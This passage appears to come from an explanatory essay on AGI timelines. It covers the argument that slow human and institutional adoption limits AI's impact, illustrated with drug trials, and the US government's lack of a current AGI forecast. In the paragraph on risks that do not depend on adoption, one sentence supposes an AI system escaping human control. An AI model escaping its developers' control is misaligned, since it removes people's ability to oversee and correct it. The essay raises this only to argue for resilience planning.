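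Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. That would make these dates less important than they seem. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed the world.

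Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a hypothetical drug takes four years to discover and six to test, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4. A health ministry that wants to know when patients will benefit would therefore learn more from studying how to shorten trials than from a better estimate of when AGI will arrive, and Kapoor and colleagues want that kind of research.

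They also doubt that success on checkable tasks shows how close AI is to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, since they take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously.

People who expect a rapid transformation reply that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks. It might simulate clinical trials well enough to replace some of them, or run new companies without the old organisations' habits. This is possible, but regulators would still have to accept the simulations, and patients would have to trust them.

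The argument is weaker for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. One copy of a model that is very good at hacking can do damage on the day someone misuses it, even to banks and hospitals that have not adopted any AI. If a system escaped human control, its developer might be the only organisation that had ever used it. For those risks, it matters a great deal when the particular capability arrives, rather than when AGI does. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand such shocks, which is useful whenever they come.

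The arrival date of AGI matters more to some agencies than to others. The Congressional Budget Office needs to know when AI will change output and wages, and slow adoption could delay those changes until many years after AGI arrives. An agency that guards against cyberattacks cannot rely on such a delay.

### Where the US government's statements fit

In the table, companies expect AGI by 2029, while the White House called it "very unlikely" before October 2036. The White House and Hassabis conflict most clearly because their definitions are similar, but Hassabis made his statement after ten more years of progress. He moved his own estimate by four years in nine months, so someone could consistently have agreed with the White House in 2016 and with him in 2026.

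Individual American officials have disagreed over much the same range as people outside government. Buchanan's expectation of something close to AGI by January 2029 would fit among the companies' timelines. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI is nearer to Marcus's view.

The main difference is that the companies and forecasters have current estimates of when AGI will arrive, while the US government has published none. It has an old forecast that no later administration has formally replaced, a few personal opinions from officials, and an order for the Pentagon to plan for AGI.

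Most other governments, including those of Britain, China and the countries behind the International AI Safety Report, have also declined to give a date for AGI, so American silence is not evidence of unusual doubt about it. Von der Leyen's example suggests one reason for caution, which is that a government without its own forecasting method is likely to borrow the companies' estimates, and its endorsement can make them look independently confirmed.

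The government could narrow the gap by obtaining better evidence. Mother Jones notes that METR's access to Anthropic is still at the company's discretion, and the reporting that the White House recommended in 2016 was also voluntary. OpenAI now argues that the law should require AI labs to track and publicly report their progress towards AI that improves itself. If the labs measured that progress by a common standard and someone outside the labs checked the figures, an agency could base its forecasts on more than executives' predictions.
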